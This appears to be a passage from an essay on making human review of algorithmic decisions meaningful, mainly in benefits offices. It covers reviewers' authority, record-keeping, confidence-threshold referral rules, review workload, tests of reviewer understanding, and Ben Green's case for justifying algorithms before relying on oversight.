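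The choice blindness experiments suggest that the reason a reviewer sincerely gives may not be why she decided as she did, so the form is much more informative if the office also has her first judgement.

### Authority to overrule

Reviewers often have formal authority that they can't use. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients after comparing the income they had reported with tax records. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without a proper check.

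The same publication reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Merely stating reviewers' authority in a job description is unlikely to change this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore defines that authority to include protection from career damage where managers measure output, and recommends training on cases the system is known to have got wrong. The EDPS checklist would also let reviewers halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault.

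Giving reviewers more authority does not always improve their decisions. American judges are free to ignore risk scores, and often do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites studies in which judges used this freedom to detain more people, and were often harsher to black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. However, *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, apparently by making good use of facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances.

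The sample is small, but it suggests giving reviewers authority where they have information the system lacks. A reviewer who overrules a flag because of that information can give it as the reason. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm does not use.

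### Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

Suppose a claimant appeals two years after the flag. By then the office has corrected his address, retrained the model and moved the threshold. If it runs his claim again, it will get the score he would receive today. To find out why he was flagged, an investigator needs the data, model version, settings, score and threshold from the day of the flag. The investigator can then rerun the claim without the house move. A record of what the reviewer saw on screen and which documents she opened would also help explain her decision.

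An office that uses a language model should keep a record of the model's original output, because a rerun may not reproduce it. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Across five runs with identical settings, 5.4 per cent of the questions changed topic at least once.

Yorke also compared eight ways of setting up the task. Somebody deleted the cloud environment that held the raw outputs, and the researcher had called the model by its general name instead of a dated version. Later runs therefore could not separate variation caused by the settings from changes over time. The same problems could occur in a benefits office, since they occurred even in a study of reliability.

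Yorke proposes keeping a short record of the system's purpose, the version and settings tested, the cases left out of the test, the rule for sending outputs to a person, and who is responsible. Nobody has tested whether such a record improves scrutiny. It would cost little to keep, but an office that buys a model would also need a contract requiring the supplier to keep old versions available. Detailed logs of claimants' finances create a privacy risk, so the office should delete them once the time for appeals has passed.

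### Which cases reach the reviewer

A reviewer can correct only the cases she receives. Yorke tested a common rule that sends an output to a person if the model's confidence score is below a fixed level, in this case 0.99. Depending on the set-up, the rule sent between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of outputs for review.

The set-up with the fewest referrals was about as accurate as the others, so it did not need less checking. It was right 68.5 per cent of the time overall and 68.7 per cent on the outputs nobody would have reviewed. Under the standard set-up, the rule sent 36 per cent of outputs to a person, and the rest were 83.6 per cent accurate. Part of the variation may come from a measurement flaw. Where the model reasoned first, the program may have read the confidence score before the model reached its answer. An office could easily make the same mistake and conclude that its system rarely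 needs review.

Reviewing some claims below the threshold would also help. The EDPS checklist recommends that audits include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. A reviewer who sometimes sees unflagged claims can learn how they differ from flagged ones, which would give her at least a partial answer for a claimant who asks why the office did not pick his neighbour.

### What careful review costs

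The arithmetic is simple, but it decides a great deal. The table assumes a 40-hour week.

| Time spent on each flag | Hours for 1,000 flags | Full-time weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 0.14 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 2.1 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 12.5 |
| 30 minutes each by two reviewers | 1,000 | 25 |

An office that receives 1,000 flags a month and wants to spend half an hour on each needs about three full-time reviewers. A single reviewer would have to rush or fall behind. The EDPS checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift, and Kasneci and Kasneci call for a minimum review time in safety-critical decisions. At 30 minutes a flag, a reviewer can handle 16 in an eight-hour day, while a quota of 200 a day would leave less than two and a half minutes for each.

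### Two tests of what reviewers know

An organisation that says its reviewers understand the system could test them. The two tests below are illustrations with invented results. An office should run such tests only as exercises on copies of closed files. Otherwise, an invented fact could end up in someone's record, or a planted case could lead to an investigation of an honest claimant. The EDPS checklist likewise limits planted anomalies to situations where they harm nobody.

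In the first test, reviewers see a flagged claim with one input changed and predict whether the system would still flag it. For example, they might predict whether a claim would stay above 0.80 if the claimant had not moved. The office then runs the model to check their predictions. It chooses 40 examples so that the claim stays flagged in 20 and does not in the other 20. Otherwise, a reviewer who always answered "yes" could score well if most of the claims happened to stay flagged.

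A reviewer who gets 20 right has shown no knowledge of the model, because guessing would do as well on average. A person who guessed would get 32 or more right only about once in 11,000 attempts, so a reviewer who does that well has shown some knowledge of the model. But she may have learned only a rule of thumb, such as that house moves matter a lot, which may fail on unusual claims. The office would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

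In the second test, the office mixes 100 unflagged claims with 100 flagged ones and presents them all as flagged. Reviewers decide which deserve an investigation and explain why. Suppose they approve 92 of the flagged claims and 90 of the unflagged ones, and give equally confident reasons for both. Their approval is then almost no evidence that the system flagged a claim. Of the 182 approved claims, 50.5 per cent were really flagged, compared with 50 per cent of all 200.

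This result could mean that the reviewers find reasons to investigate anyone they believe the system has flagged, or that the system misses many claims that deserve investigation. The office could find out which by having experienced staff thoroughly examine a sample of the claims without knowing which were planted. If the reviewers had approved only 15 of the planted claims, they would clearly be using something in the files that distinguishes planted claims from flagged ones, though it might not be what the model uses.

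The experiment in *EduPanel* (2026) resembles the second test. Researchers showed experts an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after replacing some of the ratings with wrong ones. The experts usually agreed less with the planted errors than with correct ratings, and they noticed large errors more often than small ones. But they revised only 21 per cent of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, and 17 per cent after seeing a correct rating. An office should therefore look at what reviewers say about a recommendation as well as what they do with it, because some may notice a mistake and leave their decision unchanged.

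### Green's case for justifying the system first

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks governments should not rely on human review until evidence shows it works. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He found that the policies rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight required, and that most research suggests people can't.

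Green also objects that a promise of review makes a bad system look acceptable. He cites the Detroit police, who arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that if officials trust a system only because someone will frequently overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it.

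He proposes a two-stage process. First, an agency must explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be banned, and decisions that need a lot of individual judgement would normally stay with people. If the agency plans to rely on reviewers, it must test how people work with the system, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. Second, the agency publishes this explanation and any test results, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.

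More recent evidence is more encouraging than Green's survey. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI tool to check requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, and the errors it helped them avoid outweighed the ones it led them into. This weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it supports Green's main demand, because the researchers learned how well this arrangement worked by testing it.

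Green arguably asks more of algorithms than of the officials they would replace. In Amsterdam, caseworkers working without the model also wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. An agency should therefore test its existing process too and publish both results. Green's process would also give claimants a public account of why the office uses this model and this threshold, which even the best reviewer may be unable to supply. That account would not explain why a particular claim scored 0.90.

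### Objections about speed, secrecy and money

Some decisions can't wait half an hour. A soldier under rocket fire has no time to write down a first impression before consulting a score. But few of the flags discussed so far were that urgent, and a benefits office can keep paying a claimant while it checks. Much of the other work adds no time to the decision, since software can save the model version automatically and reviewers can take the tests months beforehand.

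The need for secrecy is a better reason to limit who sees the records than to keep no records at all. The results of the second test could often be published, because knowing that reviewers approved 90 planted claims would not help anyone cheat.

The objection about money is the hardest to answer, because 500 hours cost far more than 5.6. But the comparison should include other ways of choosing cases. Suppose an opaque model and a readable one each flag 1,000 claims a year, and reviewers find 300 irregular claims in the first group and 280 in the second. If testing reviewers and reconstructing disputed scores takes 200 more hours a year with the opaque model, the office spends ten hours on each of the 20 extra irregular claims. It might find more than 20 by giving those hours to its investigators.

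Using no model could cost even less, if caseworkers notice nearly as many irregular claims during their ordinary work. If they would find only 100, the opaque model may well be worth the extra expense. An office can't know which is true until it has measured all three options, and before it buys a model it should include the reviewers' time in the price.
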